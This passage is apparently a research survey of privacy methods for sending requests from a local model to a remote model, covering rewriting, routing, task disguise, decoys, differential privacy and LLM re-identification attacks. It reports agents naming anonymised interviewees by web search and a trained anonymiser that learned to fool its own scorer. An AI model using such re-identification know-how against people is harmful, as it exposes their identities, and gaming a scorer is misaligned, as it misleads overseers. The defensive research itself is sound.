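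In one failed example, a user asks for a rewrite of an email telling a colleague that Uber is the cheapest and quickest way to collect some office equipment. The local model instead sends a question about how to ship sensitive electronics safely, and the remote model returns a long guide to carriers, packaging and insurance. The final email then recommends a specialised carrier such as FedEx, contradicting what the user wanted to say. Leakage was zero in both cases.

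Li and colleagues report that the prompt creator often adds material that was not in the request. Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Your Conversations*, saw the same problem in early trials of a similar mediator and added an instruction against it. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, found that 9.2% of PAPILLON's rewrites, and 6.6% of those by a model they trained for the job, added sensitive details that the original request did not support. One rewrite of a medical question changed a child who stopped running into a child who stopped while playing with a pet Chihuahua.

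Medical questions are hard to rewrite because the answer often depends on the sensitive details. Huang and colleagues took questions in the style of medical board exams and added personal details irrelevant to the diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B alone answered 60.7% correctly. With PAPILLON and GPT-4o as the remote model, accuracy fell to 49.2%, even though the local model still had the original question when it wrote the final answer. This is probably because the remote model answered a distorted question and its answer misled the local model.

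Huang and colleagues then trained a rewriter with three billion parameters. A rewrite received the lowest possible score if it revealed any unneeded sensitive detail. Otherwise, it scored higher for keeping more of the necessary details, with a penalty for excessive length. With this rewriter, the same local model answered 66.7% of the questions correctly, and 4.2% of the rewrites contained an unneeded sensitive detail, compared with 46.7% of PAPILLON's. A small model can therefore learn to select what a task needs better than an untrained model more than twice its size. Still, GPT-4o answered 79.5% correctly when it saw the full questions.

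### Details that identify in combination

PUPA labels mostly explicit identifiers, such as names, companies and places. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people also reveal medical conditions and other private facts that are harder to extract. A rewrite can therefore score zero leakage and still contain many quasi-identifiers, which are details that can identify a person when combined. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a judge model flagged 50.8% of PAPILLON's rewrites as containing details that could together identify someone. Their own trained rewriter did only somewhat better, at 39.6%.

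Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), who also co-wrote PAPILLON, tried to include this risk in the optimisation. Their paper, *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, estimates *k*, the number of people who match everything a text reveals. A language model guesses the size of the relevant population and the share of it with each trait, and the program multiplies these numbers. The score is log₂ *k* as a percentage of log₂ of 400 million, roughly the number of English speakers. A text that fits 1,000 people scores 35, and one that fits 100,000 scores 58.

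The new score changed little for most models, perhaps because the estimator often had too little information and defaulted to the full 400 million. Li, Yu and Hirschberg had not included ordinary leakage in the optimisation goal, and it rose for several models. With Llama 3.1 8B, quality on the PUPA test set rose from 74.7% to 82.8%, but leakage also rose, from 24.9% to 35.8%. Llama 3.2 3B improved on both, with leakage falling from 29.1% to 11.0%.

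*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) suggests that small models are poor at finding such combinations. It gives a model a message, a profile of the sender and a policy on what the sender may disclose. The model has to find the groups of details that together reveal something the policy forbids disclosing. The best proprietary model scored 75.4 out of 100, and the best model with at most 14 billion parameters scored 24.2. To get the stronger model's help with this task, a user would have to show it the unedited message.

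### Privacy-R1: deciding sentence by sentence

Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy-R1* that rewriting a whole request at once breaks the links between its parts and removes details the task needs. Their system splits the request into sentences and sends each one to either the local or the remote model. The local model then combines the results. A small neural network, separate from the local language model, reads all the sentences together before deciding where to send each one. In a test on medical messages, the full system scored 88.4% on quality, compared with 75.2% for a version that judged each sentence alone.

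Hui and colleagues first trained the router to keep every sentence with a personal identifier on the device. They then used *reinforcement learning*, in which the router tries different choices and learns from a reward:

*R* = *G* − λ · *L*²

*G* is 1 if the final answer is at least as good as the reference answer and 0 otherwise, *L* is leakage, and λ sets how heavily leakage counts. At the default λ of 5, leaking 20% of the private items lowers the score by 0.2, so it is worthwhile if it turns a bad answer into a good one. Leaking 45% lowers the score by slightly more than 1, which is more than a good answer adds.

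Squaring the leakage discourages rare but severe failures. When Hui and colleagues used a penalty proportional to leakage instead, quality hardly changed, but the share of requests that leaked more than 80% of their private items rose from 1.1% to 16.2%. Users can also choose a stricter λ. In the same tests, raising it from 1 to 20 lowered leakage from 15.5% to 1.2% and quality from 90.1% to 79.2%.

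On PUPA, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model, Privacy-R1 reached 86.1% quality and 4.5% leakage, compared with PAPILLON's 85.5% and 7.5%. The difference in quality is one or two answers. The improvement was larger on medical messages into which GPT-5 had inserted invented identifiers, where Privacy-R1 reached 89.5% quality and 5.1% leakage, compared with PAPILLON's 82.0% and 9.2%. A good router did not make up for a very weak local model. With the one-billion-parameter Llama, Privacy-R1 still leaked 25.0% on PUPA.

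Privacy-R1's advantage over purely local answers is smaller than Hui and colleagues suggest. They give Llama 3.1 8B alone a quality score of 71.8% on PUPA, but in the PAPILLON paper that is the pipeline's score before optimisation, and the local model alone scored 81.5%. Measured against 81.5%, Privacy-R1 gained 4.6 points rather than 14.3. The router that had learned only to keep identifiers local scored 78.5%, which is worse than the local model alone.

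### PEEP: letting the user say what to hide

PAPILLON and Privacy-R1 apply one definition of private information to everyone. Joan may not mind revealing her age but want to keep her medication secret, while another patient may feel the opposite. *Controlling What You Share* (Ramírez, Birch and Titov, 2025) lets users state their own preferences in a *privacy profile*, a short instruction in ordinary language such as "don't mention my job, but my children's ages are fine".

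The local model rewrites the request to fit the profile and then checks its own rewrite. If the rewrite passes, it goes to the remote model, and the local model uses the answer to write the final reply. If it fails, the local model answers alone.

To test this, Ramírez and colleagues built PEEP, a dataset of 15,282 WildChat requests in 64 languages. It covers 21 kinds of personal information, including religion, habits and hobbies. For most kinds, a simulated coin toss decided whether the imagined user would share each item, and a language model wrote a profile from these decisions. In the results below, the remote model is GPT-4o. Success means an answer at least as good as GPT-4o's reply to the full request, and leakage counts only the items the profile protects.

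| Local model | Success alone | Success with GPT-4o | Protected items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, trained | 38.3% | 63.6% | 7% |
| Llama 8B, untrained | 44.3% | 52.9% | 8% |
| Llama 8B, trained | 44.3% | 68.0% | 6% |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 60.0% | 66.6% | 12% |

Ramírez and colleagues ran the whole procedure on thousands of requests and trained each step on the successful runs. The 8B model then slightly outperformed a model almost nine times its size that had not been trained this way, and leaked half as much. Little of this improvement came from learning to write better answers. When they trained the 8B model to imitate GPT-4o's replies and used it alone, its success rate was only 51.2%.

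The trained 8B model partly followed the profiles, since it passed on 33% of the items that users allowed and 6% of those they protected. It leaked almost no email addresses or card numbers. Its leak rates were highest for religion (12%), habits (10%) and whether the user had children (9%), which are often only implied in a text.

One of the paper's examples shows how a rewrite can disclose something the user explicitly wanted withheld. A father asks for a more professional version of a short description of himself. His profile allows mention of his three children but forbids, among other things, mention of his city, his job and his love of the outdoors. The rewritten request leaves out the city and reduces his job to "a creative field", but it still says that he enjoys spending time outdoors.

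Like PAPILLON and Privacy-R1, this system handles one request at a time. None of the three experiments shows how much a provider could learn from a long conversation in which each message reveals a little more.

### PUPA with newer local models

Small models have improved so much since 2024 that PUPA may no longer be a useful test of delegation. *P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) used 600 PUPA requests, with GPT-4o as the remote model and GPT-4o's answers as the standard for quality. The best local model was Gemma 4 E2B, a small model released in 2026.

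| Method with Gemma 4 E2B | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 87.7% | 0% |
| PAPILLON, with instructions optimised again | 87.0% | 78.8% |
| P2Skill | 69.0% | 15.6% |

P2Skill splits a request into smaller tasks, then answers each one locally or sends it to the remote model, rewriting it first if it contains private details. It leaked much less than PAPILLON, but its answers were much worse. On these requests, both systems gave up some privacy without improving on the local model's own answers.

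That result may not hold for harder questions. PUPA consists largely of emails, applications and business documents, which a small model can now write well, and GPT-4o is far behind the best remote models of 2026. Users most need a remote model for requests that are too hard for the local model, but Ryu and colleagues did not select such requests.

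## Hiding what the task is about: PriCon

PAPILLON and its successors try to hide who is asking, but the remote model can still see what the user wants done, which may also be secret. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a public-health authority that has to share scarce medical supplies among hospitals after a sudden rise in infections. Even if its mediator removes every hospital's name, stock level and demand, the request still describes hospitals competing for limited supplies, and a reader may conclude that an outbreak is under way. Similarly, a request to restructure a small firm's debt suggests that the firm is short of cash, even without the amounts.

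PriCon, a system published in September 2026, sends the remote model a different problem whose solution also solves the original one. It assumes a trusted device and an honest-but-curious provider.

### Context and operation

Wang and colleagues divide the purpose of a request into two parts. *Task context* is the field of application, the entities involved and the background, here hospitals, medical supplies and a shortage. *Task operation* is the computation or decision the user asks for, with its objective and main constraints, here allocating a limited stock to minimize the harm from shortages.

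The user can protect the context, the operation, or both. The authority may not mind if the provider learns that it is allocating something, as long as the hospitals stay hidden. If the outbreak is already public, the authority may want to hide only how it ranks the hospitals. But the context can reveal the operation, since hospitals and limited stocks suggest an allocation problem. PriCon therefore changes the context even when the user wants to protect only the operation.

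### From hospitals to network routes

The mediator first writes the problem as mathematics. The types of supply don't compete with each other, so it can treat each one separately. Suppose hospital *h* needs *d*ₕ units, has priority *w*ₕ and receives *x*ₕ units, and there are *B* units in stock. The problem is then to

minimise Σ *w*ₕ · ℓₕ(*d*ₕ − *x*ₕ)

subject to Σ *x*ₕ ≤ *B*, where each *x*ₕ is a whole number from 0 to *d*ₕ

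and ℓₕ measures the harm that a shortage does at hospital *h*.

To hide the context, the mediator turns hospitals into "demand groups" and supplies into "resource types". This still sounds like rationing, so the mediator adds a cover story in which computing jobs compete for time on GPUs, the processors that train AI models. The remote model receives placeholders instead of quantities and returns a general method that goes through the jobs one by one, tracks the capacity used, and keeps the cheapest way of reaching each total.

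In the paper's example, three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units, their priorities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there are ten units in stock. The device puts these numbers into the method and gets 6, 2 and 2 units for the three jobs, then matches each job to a hospital using a table that never leaves the device. Wang and colleagues don't specify ℓ for this example, but squaring the shortage gives the same answer, with a total harm of 0.5 · 2² + 0.3 · 3² + 0.2 · 5² = 9.7.

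To hide the operation as well, the mediator turns the allocation into a search for the shortest path through a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. The graph has one layer of points for each hospital, and the point (*h*, *b*) means that the first *h* hospitals have received *b* units in total. A link from (*h* − 1, *b* − *x*) to (*h*, *b*) means that hospital *h* receives *x* units, and the link has length *w*ₕ · ℓₕ(*d*ₕ − *x*). Every path from the start to the last layer is a possible allocation, and the shortest path is the best one.

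In the new cover story, the remote model has to find the cheapest route from a source gateway to a destination gateway in a communication network. The device applies the returned method to its own graph and finds the path (0,0) → (1,6) → (2,8) → (3,10). The second number in each pair rises by 6, 2 and 2, the same allocation as before.

Before sending a message, the mediator checks whether it reveals private values or the task's purpose, and whether the answer can be translated back. If the returned method fails on the device, the mediator sends a follow-up request that keeps to the cover story. It also stores successful disguises and reuses them for similar problems. This reuse cut the number of rounds by about 80% in some harder cases.

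### What the remote model could guess

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks from ten families, including logic puzzles, budget allocation and Python coding. They tested three models as the mediator, with DeepSeek-V4 Pro as the remote model. DeepSeek-V4 Pro then read everything it had received and guessed the context, the operation and the pair. The ranges below span the results for the three mediators.

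| What the remote model receives | Context guessed | Operation guessed | Both guessed | Rounds | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full request | 94–98% | 95–99% | 95–98% | 1 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Request without private values | 93–96% | 95–99% | 93–96% | 1 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Request among 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 6–7% | 8–9 | 2.5–2.9 |
| Request among 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 3–4% | 36–40 | 11.4–12.7 |
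| PriCon, hiding the context | 0% | 31–59% | 0% | 6–7 | 2.0 |
| PriCon, hiding both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7 | 2.3–2.5 |

These results are for the remote model's first guess. Even with five guesses, it almost never succeeded when both parts were hidden. Most of the protection came from turning the task into a graph problem. When the mediator hid both parts and sent the graph problem without a cover story, the first guess was still right at most 3% of the time.

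The success rate was 100% in every row of the table and with every mediator, so disguising these tasks did not lower it. Because the rate never varied, we can't tell from these results how much disguise would lower it on problems that are hard for the remote model too.

The guessing test may also have been too easy to pass. Wang and colleagues don't report telling the guessing model that a request might be disguised. A model that takes the cover story at face value will answer "network routing" and be wrong. A provider that knows about PriCon would look for other problems with the same structure. It might still not guess hospitals, because many problems share that structure, but it also knows who its customers are and would find it odd if a health authority suddenly asked about GPU scheduling.

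### Can a model disguise a problem it can't solve?

PriCon depends on the mediator to reformulate a problem that the mediator itself needs help with. The experiment is weak evidence that a small model can do this. Its three "local" models were GPT-4o-mini (which PAPILLON used as its remote model), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash, all of which people mostly use as hosted services.

The choice of tasks makes the result harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks that all three models had failed to complete alone. A model could have failed because its reasoning was faulty, because the input was too long, or because a program ran out of time. A model that can't fit a long document into its memory may still interpret the problem correctly and restate it easily.

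In the paper's examples, the mediator solves much of the problem by reformulating it. Once it has turned the hospital problem into a layered graph, a standard shortest-path routine, freely available in software libraries, can solve the rest.

Another example is a logic puzzle about five people, their floors, pets and occupations. PriCon hides the operation by turning it into planning a menu on a board of cards, where each card is a partial solution and the board contains only permitted combinations. To fill in the board, the device has to work out which combinations satisfy all the clues, which means solving the puzzle. A short program could do this by trying every possibility, but then the user wouldn't need the remote model. The six clues also don't determine the answer to the puzzle's last question, which pet the engineer keeps. Both the dog and the cat are possible, so it is unclear what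 a correct answer to such a task would be.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative LLM Numerical Reasoning with Local Data Protection*, ran a more informative test with mediators of three to four billion parameters. Their system changes the topic of questions about financial reports. In one example, an airline spent $9,896 million on fuel, which was 23.6% of its operating expenses, and the user wants to know the total operating expenses. The mediator changes fuel costs into advertising revenue, and a simple program replaces the numbers. GPT-4o returns a few lines of Python, and the device puts the real numbers back and runs the code to compute 9,896 / 0.236 = 41,932, or $41,932 million. Changing the topic hides only the context, since GPT-4o can still tell that it is computing a total from a part and a percentage.

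The results below are for Llama 3.2 3B on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. Accuracy is a percentage of GPT-4o's accuracy when given the full question. To measure leakage, a judge model assessed whether the rewritten text uses information from the original.

| Method | Relative accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone, one attempt | 54.0% | 0% |
| Local model alone, majority of seven attempts | 68.6% | 0% |
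| Untrained rewriter, numbers swapped back by program | 42.2% | 15.1% |
| Trained rewriter, local model adapts the solution | 65.0% | 5.9% |
| Trained rewriter, numbers swapped back by program | 90.1% | 5.9% |

Without training, the small model could not reliably restate the problem. It changed numbers or broke the logic, and the results were worse than not asking for help. After training on 5,762 rewrites by GPT-4o, it restated problems well, even though those examples came from a different dataset. It was also poor at adapting GPT-4o's solution to the original question, so ordinary code handled that step.

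So a weak model can learn one narrow kind of translation from a stronger one. Changing the operation is harder because it requires finding a different mathematical problem with the same solution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for complex tasks, and neither experiment shows a three-billion-parameter model doing it.

### Questions tied to their subject

Some questions can't be moved to another subject. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking about the effects of a particular medicine, and suggest answering such questions from a knowledge base on the device. Joan's question is one of these, because asking about GPUs instead wouldn't get her advice on rowing while taking warfarin.

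Yao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local vs. External*, split such questions into more general ones and let the local model combine the answers. They train the model that writes the sub-questions against a second model that tries to reconstruct the original. In a test on biomedical questions with a three-billion-parameter local model, an attacker tried to pick the text behind each question from a list of candidates. The attacker's first choice was right 18.4% of the time, compared with 19.3% to 21.5% when the questions came from four other methods, so the gain in secrecy was small. The answers' overlap with the reference answers (ROUGE-L) improved from 12.6 for the local model alone to 16.4, while sending the full question scored 19.2.

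One of PriCon's examples shows why this is difficult. The user asks how a signalling pathway called Wnt works in cartilage cells, and the mediator instead sends three general questions about cell biology. One is about proteins that influence genes without binding to DNA, and writing it requires knowing that the relevant protein is one of these. Another doesn't mention Wnt, but the remote model's reply uses Wnt as an example.

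### Decoy queries

A *decoy query* is a false request that the mediator sends along with the real one. The provider can read every request but doesn't know which is real. In the simplest method, which *SharedRequest* (2026) describes, the mediator copies the request with different private details, sends all the versions and keeps only the answer to the real one. Joan's question about a hip replacement at 67 might go out with one about a knee replacement at 54. The cost grows with the number of versions, so *SharedRequest* groups similar requests to share the cost. *PromptPET* (2026) puts the alternatives into a single message, such as "therapist" as option A and "dentist" as option B, and a simple program discards the answer to the decoy.

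Wang and colleagues' comparison used decoys from PrivShield, a system for household commands that Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) described in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*. PrivShield has the local model generate commands unrelated to the real one. Larger local models produced more convincing decoys, because the attacker was in effect trying to tell a human's words from a machine's. PrivShield was not designed for logic puzzles or budgets, so the comparison with PriCon may understate how effective decoys can be.

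*GS-Chaff* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets better results with a mediator of only one billion parameters. The mediator first makes the sensitive details in the real query vaguer, then writes decoys, typically four, in the same style and with the same level of detail. Two GPT-4-Turbo agents, which knew that each batch contained one real query, tried to find it, and a third agent made the final choice. That choice was right 22.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for random guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy on medical exam questions was 86.5% with this protection and 87.0% without it.

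This suggests that a very weak model can compete with a much stronger one at writing decoys, probably because a plausible question is far easier to write than a good answer. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, though. Another test in the paper implies that attackers found the real query only 10.5% of the time on the same legal benchmark, well below chance, so the two tests can't have measured the same thing.

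Decoys also offer no protection if the real query identifies the user. Zhou and colleagues did not test an attacker who compares several sessions. If Joan asks about her hip every week and the decoys keep changing, her hip will soon stand out as the only recurring subject.

### Noise with a mathematical guarantee

These methods worked against the particular attackers in the tests, and a more capable attacker might do better. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn, however capable. It requires the mediator to change the text at random. A random procedure *M* satisfies the definition if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′* that differ in one protected item, and for every possible output *y*,

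Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) = *y*]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. A larger ε means less noise and less privacy. If ε is 0, the output reveals nothing about the item. If ε is 1, any output is at most about 2.7 times as likely with one value of the item as with another.

A common procedure is *randomised response*. If an item has *k* possible values, the mediator keeps the true one with probability e^ε / (e^ε + *k* − 1) and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. If Joan's town, Hexham, is one of ten possible towns, it stays in the message 23% of the time with ε = 1 and 94% with ε = 5. Gaikwad (2025) derives this probability in *AVEC* as an upper limit on how often any attacker can recover the value. The limit holds if all ten towns are equally likely beforehand and nothing else in the message points to one of them. Repetition weakens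 the protection because the values of ε add up. If Joan mentions her town in five messages with ε = 1 each, the overall guarantee is only ε = 5.

In *PRISM*, Zhan, Shen and colleagues apply randomised response to prompts. A program on the device finds names, places, dates and similar items, and estimates how sensitive the prompt is. It then sends the prompt to the remote model unchanged, answers it locally, or uses both models. When it uses both, it randomises the category of each sensitive item and then its value. The remote model writes an outline from the altered prompt, and the local model uses the original prompt to turn that outline into an answer.

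The noise can make a prompt very strange. In the paper's example, a user plans a six-day trip to New York in August with a friend called Alice, but the remote model receives a prompt about a trip to "Bibury Town in 2006 with my friend Monday".

GPT-4o rated the answers to 160 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. PRISM scored 6.88, compared with 5.09 for the local model alone and 8.14 for sending everything unchanged. It took 7.9 seconds per prompt, less than half as long as the local model alone. But a quarter of the prompts were general questions chosen because they contained nothing sensitive, and PRISM's average includes prompts that were sent unchanged, so the average doesn't measure the quality of answers to altered prompts alone. Quality hardly varied as ε went from 0.01 (almost pure noise) to 100 (almost no noise), so the randomised details probably had little effect on the scores.

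PRISM's guarantee covers only the items the program finds and randomises. The rest of the sentence goes out as the user typed it, and prompts sent unchanged get no protection. The choice of route can also reveal something about the protected items. PRISM always takes the highest-scoring route, and Gaikwad proves that a fixed rule like this can't satisfy differential privacy for any ε if changing one protected item can change the route.

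Zhan and colleagues also make a mistake in dividing the total ε between category and value. For the most sensitive items, they give the category a larger ε and describe this as stronger protection, but a larger ε means less noise and so weaker protection. They did not test any attack that might have revealed such weaknesses.

Adding noise to more of the text would protect more of the prompt, but it can make the question unanswerable. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, two differential privacy methods cut GPT-4o's accuracy on medical exam questions from 87.0% to 27.5% and 29.5%, below the 30.4% that a local model with seven billion parameters achieved on its own.

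## What a stronger model can recover from cleaned text

Without a guarantee like that of differential privacy, a mediator's protection depends on whether the reader can identify the user from the details that remain. A model that has read much of the web and can search it may identify Joan from a hip operation, a rowing crew and a market town, even if those details mean nothing to another reader.

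### AgentDoxx

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how often models can make that connection. Wen and Li chose 822 people who had introduced themselves by name on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer strangers' questions, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A model used the facts on those pages to write an imaginary interview with each person about using AI at work. The interviews hinted at employers and publications instead of naming them, and Wen and Li removed all names of people before the test. Human evaluators could not tell the interviews from real ones (they judged 49.3% correctly).

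Wen and Li then asked 15 model configurations to name each speaker. They tested four of the models both with and without web search. The models with search could make up to ten searches per interview, but got no results from r/IAmA.

The five best configurations named 47.0% to 48.3% of the speakers. Two of these used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so no provider can block this use. Without web search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and weaker model, named 2.8%.

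In about half of their successes with search available, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash produced the right name before searching, then used search to confirm it. Keeping a model off the web would therefore remove only part of the risk.

The models' stated confidence was also a fairly good indicator of whether they were right. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those given with high confidence. An attacker with no answer key can therefore discard the names given with lower confidence.

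Some people are harder to identify. On average, the configurations confidently named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, probably because a university, a research topic and a publication list together fit very few people. In Wen and Li's preliminary study of 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, a smaller model consistently identified only 43 people (3.4%). Everyone in AgentDoxx has web pages about them, but Joan's only public trace may be a crew list on a club website, so she would be harder to name than a professor.

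### More cleaning, and what 85.3% means

Wen and Li cleaned 143 of the interviews further, using the masking tool Presidio to hide the remaining named entities. At least one of 12 configurations still identified 85.3% of the speakers.

That is a share of a sample, which Wen and Li drew only from the 506 interviews (out of 822) on which at least one of the 12 configurations had already succeeded. They took some from each level of difficulty. The sample also leans towards easy cases. Kimi K3 named 97.2% of the sample's speakers before the extra masking, whereas no configuration had named more than about 78% of the 506.

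| Further cleaning | Text changed | Average of 12 attackers | Kimi K3 | GPT-4.1 Mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% | 42.0% |
| Presidio masks | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% | 26.6% |
| Presidio masks, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% | 18.9% |
| Plausible false details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% | 15.4% |
| Risky phrases removed by a trained 7B model | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% | 11.2% |

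After Presidio's masking, Kimi K3 alone identified 85.3% of the speakers, the same share as all 12 attackers together. Either the other 11 identified nobody that Kimi K3 missed, or the combined figure is too low. With false details, the attackers together identified 69% of the speakers, while the best single attacker identified 57%.

Presidio gave little protection because most of the clues were in ordinary wording, such as a job description next to a project and a length of time. Replacing such details with false ones, as SurrogateShield does with names, worked better. But several models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and kept their original guess at the person's identity.

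The last row of the table is the most encouraging for a mediator. GPT-5.4-mini read the attackers' searches and some of their reasoning, and marked the phrases that had identified the speakers. Wen and Li trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on these markings. It learned to find about half of the marked text, and removing what it flagged halved the attackers' average success. A small model can thus learn to find identifying clues once stronger models have revealed them, though Kimi K3 still named more than half of the speakers.

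The result for any of these methods depends on which model is used as the attacker. When Presidio masked the text, GPT-4.1 Mini failed on nearly three quarters of the sample, while Kimi K3 failed on about one in seven.

### Guess, edit, guess again

A mediator can also test its own text before sending it by trying to infer private attributes from it, such as age, location and income. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) calls this *adversarial anonymisation*. One model tries to guess the attributes, and another changes the phrases that made the guesses possible.

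If *t*₀ is the original text and *A*ᵢ is the set of guesses in round *i*, then

*A*ᵢ = Guess(*t*ᵢ) and *t*ᵢ₊₁ = Edit(*t*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ)

The loop ends when *A*ᵢ is empty or after a fixed number of rounds. The guesser receives only the current version, as an outside reader would.

In one of the paper's examples, someone writes that they walked over to see "this left shark thing" live after their final exams. A masking filter finds no place name to remove. But the "left shark" was part of the halftime show at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, so a guesser that knows this can infer where the writer lived. The editor could then replace the phrase with something vaguer, such as "a funny moment in a show".

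Staab and colleagues judge a text by what a strong model can still infer from it, rather than by how many private phrases were removed. Suppose a writer says they are 25 and that they were nine when the first iPhone came out. Removing one statement removes half of the private phrases, but the age is still easy to infer from the other. In the paper's tests, three rounds of guessing and editing lowered the share of attributes that an adversary inferred correctly from 66.3% to 45.3%.

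### When the guesser is weaker than the reader

An empty set of guesses means only that this guesser found nothing. If the model on Joan's laptop has no information about the left shark, it will stop at once and send the comment unchanged. More rounds won't help, because the editor changes only what the guesser flags. A stronger remote guesser might catch the clue, but Joan would have to send it the original text.

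Staab and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence of this. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B hid more in every round, but Yi-34B, a weaker model, made little progress on two of the four attributes that the paper reports separately.

Weak guessers can also find clues that do not exist. In *Look Twice before You Leap*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the loop with an untrained Llama 3 8B and tested the results with the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek inferred 44.4% of the private attributes from the original texts and 19.5% from the edited ones. When DeepSeek did the guessing and editing itself, it could still infer 20.6%. Llama hid slightly more because these false clues led it to delete a great deal of harmless text. Its edited texts scored 0.73 out of 1 for utility, compared with 0.83 for DeepSeek's.

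Duan and colleagues' remedy, RLAA, requires no training. The small model has a third role, as an arbitrator that rates how well the text supports each guess. Only well-supported guesses reach the editor, and the loop stops when none remain. This raised utility to 0.88, but DeepSeek's success rate also rose slightly, to 21.3%. On posts about health conditions, the arbitrator raised utility and lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 15.9% to 11.4%.

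Human annotators checked the arbitrator's decisions and found that Llama 3 8B kept 95.5% of the genuine leaks, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 85.7%. The arbitrator prevents needless editing, but it can't add a clue that the guesser overlooked, such as the left shark.

### Training a small model for this one job

*GRASP* trains the small model to be better at both guessing and editing. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, first had Llama 3.1 8B imitate examples of adversarial anonymisation by GPT-4o. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight versions of each text and a frozen copy of it scored them:

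*R* = 0.9 · *P* + 0.1 · *U*

*P* = 0.7 · (1 − share of attributes guessed) + 0.3 · (1 − average confidence)

*U* measures how readable and faithful the new text is. A version scored −1 if it lost too much meaning, or if it was less than half or more than twice the original length.

The reward penalises every confident guess, even a wrong one. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised only correct guesses, the model learned to reword clues just enough to mislead its frozen copy. GLM-5, the stronger model used for testing, could still interpret many of the disguised clues. On the harder of two test sets, it inferred 43.0% of the attributes, compared with 37.7% under the normal reward. This is the most direct evidence that text that misleads a local model can still reveal attributes to a stronger one. However, the model penalised only for correct guesses also edited more lightly, which may explain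 part of the difference.

The main test set contains 723 synthetic comments, and the hard set contains 500 texts whose clues come from context rather than explicit statements. In each pair of results below, GLM-5 was the attacker and also scored how much of the original meaning remained.

| Method | Main: inferred | Main: meaning kept | Hard: inferred | Hard: meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
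| Azure masking tool | 61.0% | 0.94 | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, best overall score | 26.0% | 0.61 | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

An eight-billion-parameter model can hide more than a loop run by a much stronger commercial model, but it loses some of the text's meaning in the process. On the hard set, GRASP's overall score, which combines privacy and utility, was slightly lower than the scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its protection is also uneven. On the main set, GLM-5 inferred income correctly in 56.1% of cases before editing and in 53.6% after the most private version.

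When everything runs locally, one full round of guessing and editing takes 13.8 seconds, so the five rounds that GRASP allows would take more than a minute.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, and Duan and colleagues, measured how closely a rewritten text resembles the original. They did not measure whether another model can still do something useful with it. A rewrite that keeps 42% of Joan's meaning might still get her a good answer if it mentions the operation and the warfarin. It might equally omit both, since neither system has information about what she wants to ask.

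### Cleaning text against agents that search

The attackers in these tests guessed attributes without searching the web. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested a cleaning method called AURA against three models that could search. The test used 53 of Anthropic's real interviews. An earlier attack had traced each one to a particular person or a small group, and experts could check the evidence.

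AURA first has a search agent try to identify the speaker. A model then uses the clues the agent relied on to work out which categories need protection, such as research area or software tools, in addition to eight standard attributes. Staab and colleagues' loop edits the text, and a comparison with the original shows which phrases it changed. A model then writes four sets of replacements for just those phrases, and AURA picks the set that reveals least. If two sets are equally safe, it picks the one that preserves more content.

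The table shows how many of the 53 speakers each attacker identified. "Content kept" combines facts about the speaker with what the speaker said about AI.

| Cleaning method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop, GPT-4.1 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, Qwen3.5 35B, standard attributes | 3 | 12 | 5 | 72.9% |
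| AURA, Qwen3.5 35B, added categories | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| Heavy random word changes (ε = 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

Li, Wen and Li describe the Qwen versions, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, as suitable for local use. They lacked the computing power to run these models themselves and used a hosted service, but this matters little because a user could download the same models. The best version has a bigger problem, because another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the original interview and searched the web to choose the added categories. A user who copied this setup would show the uncleaned text to an outside model and send its most revealing phrases to a search engine.

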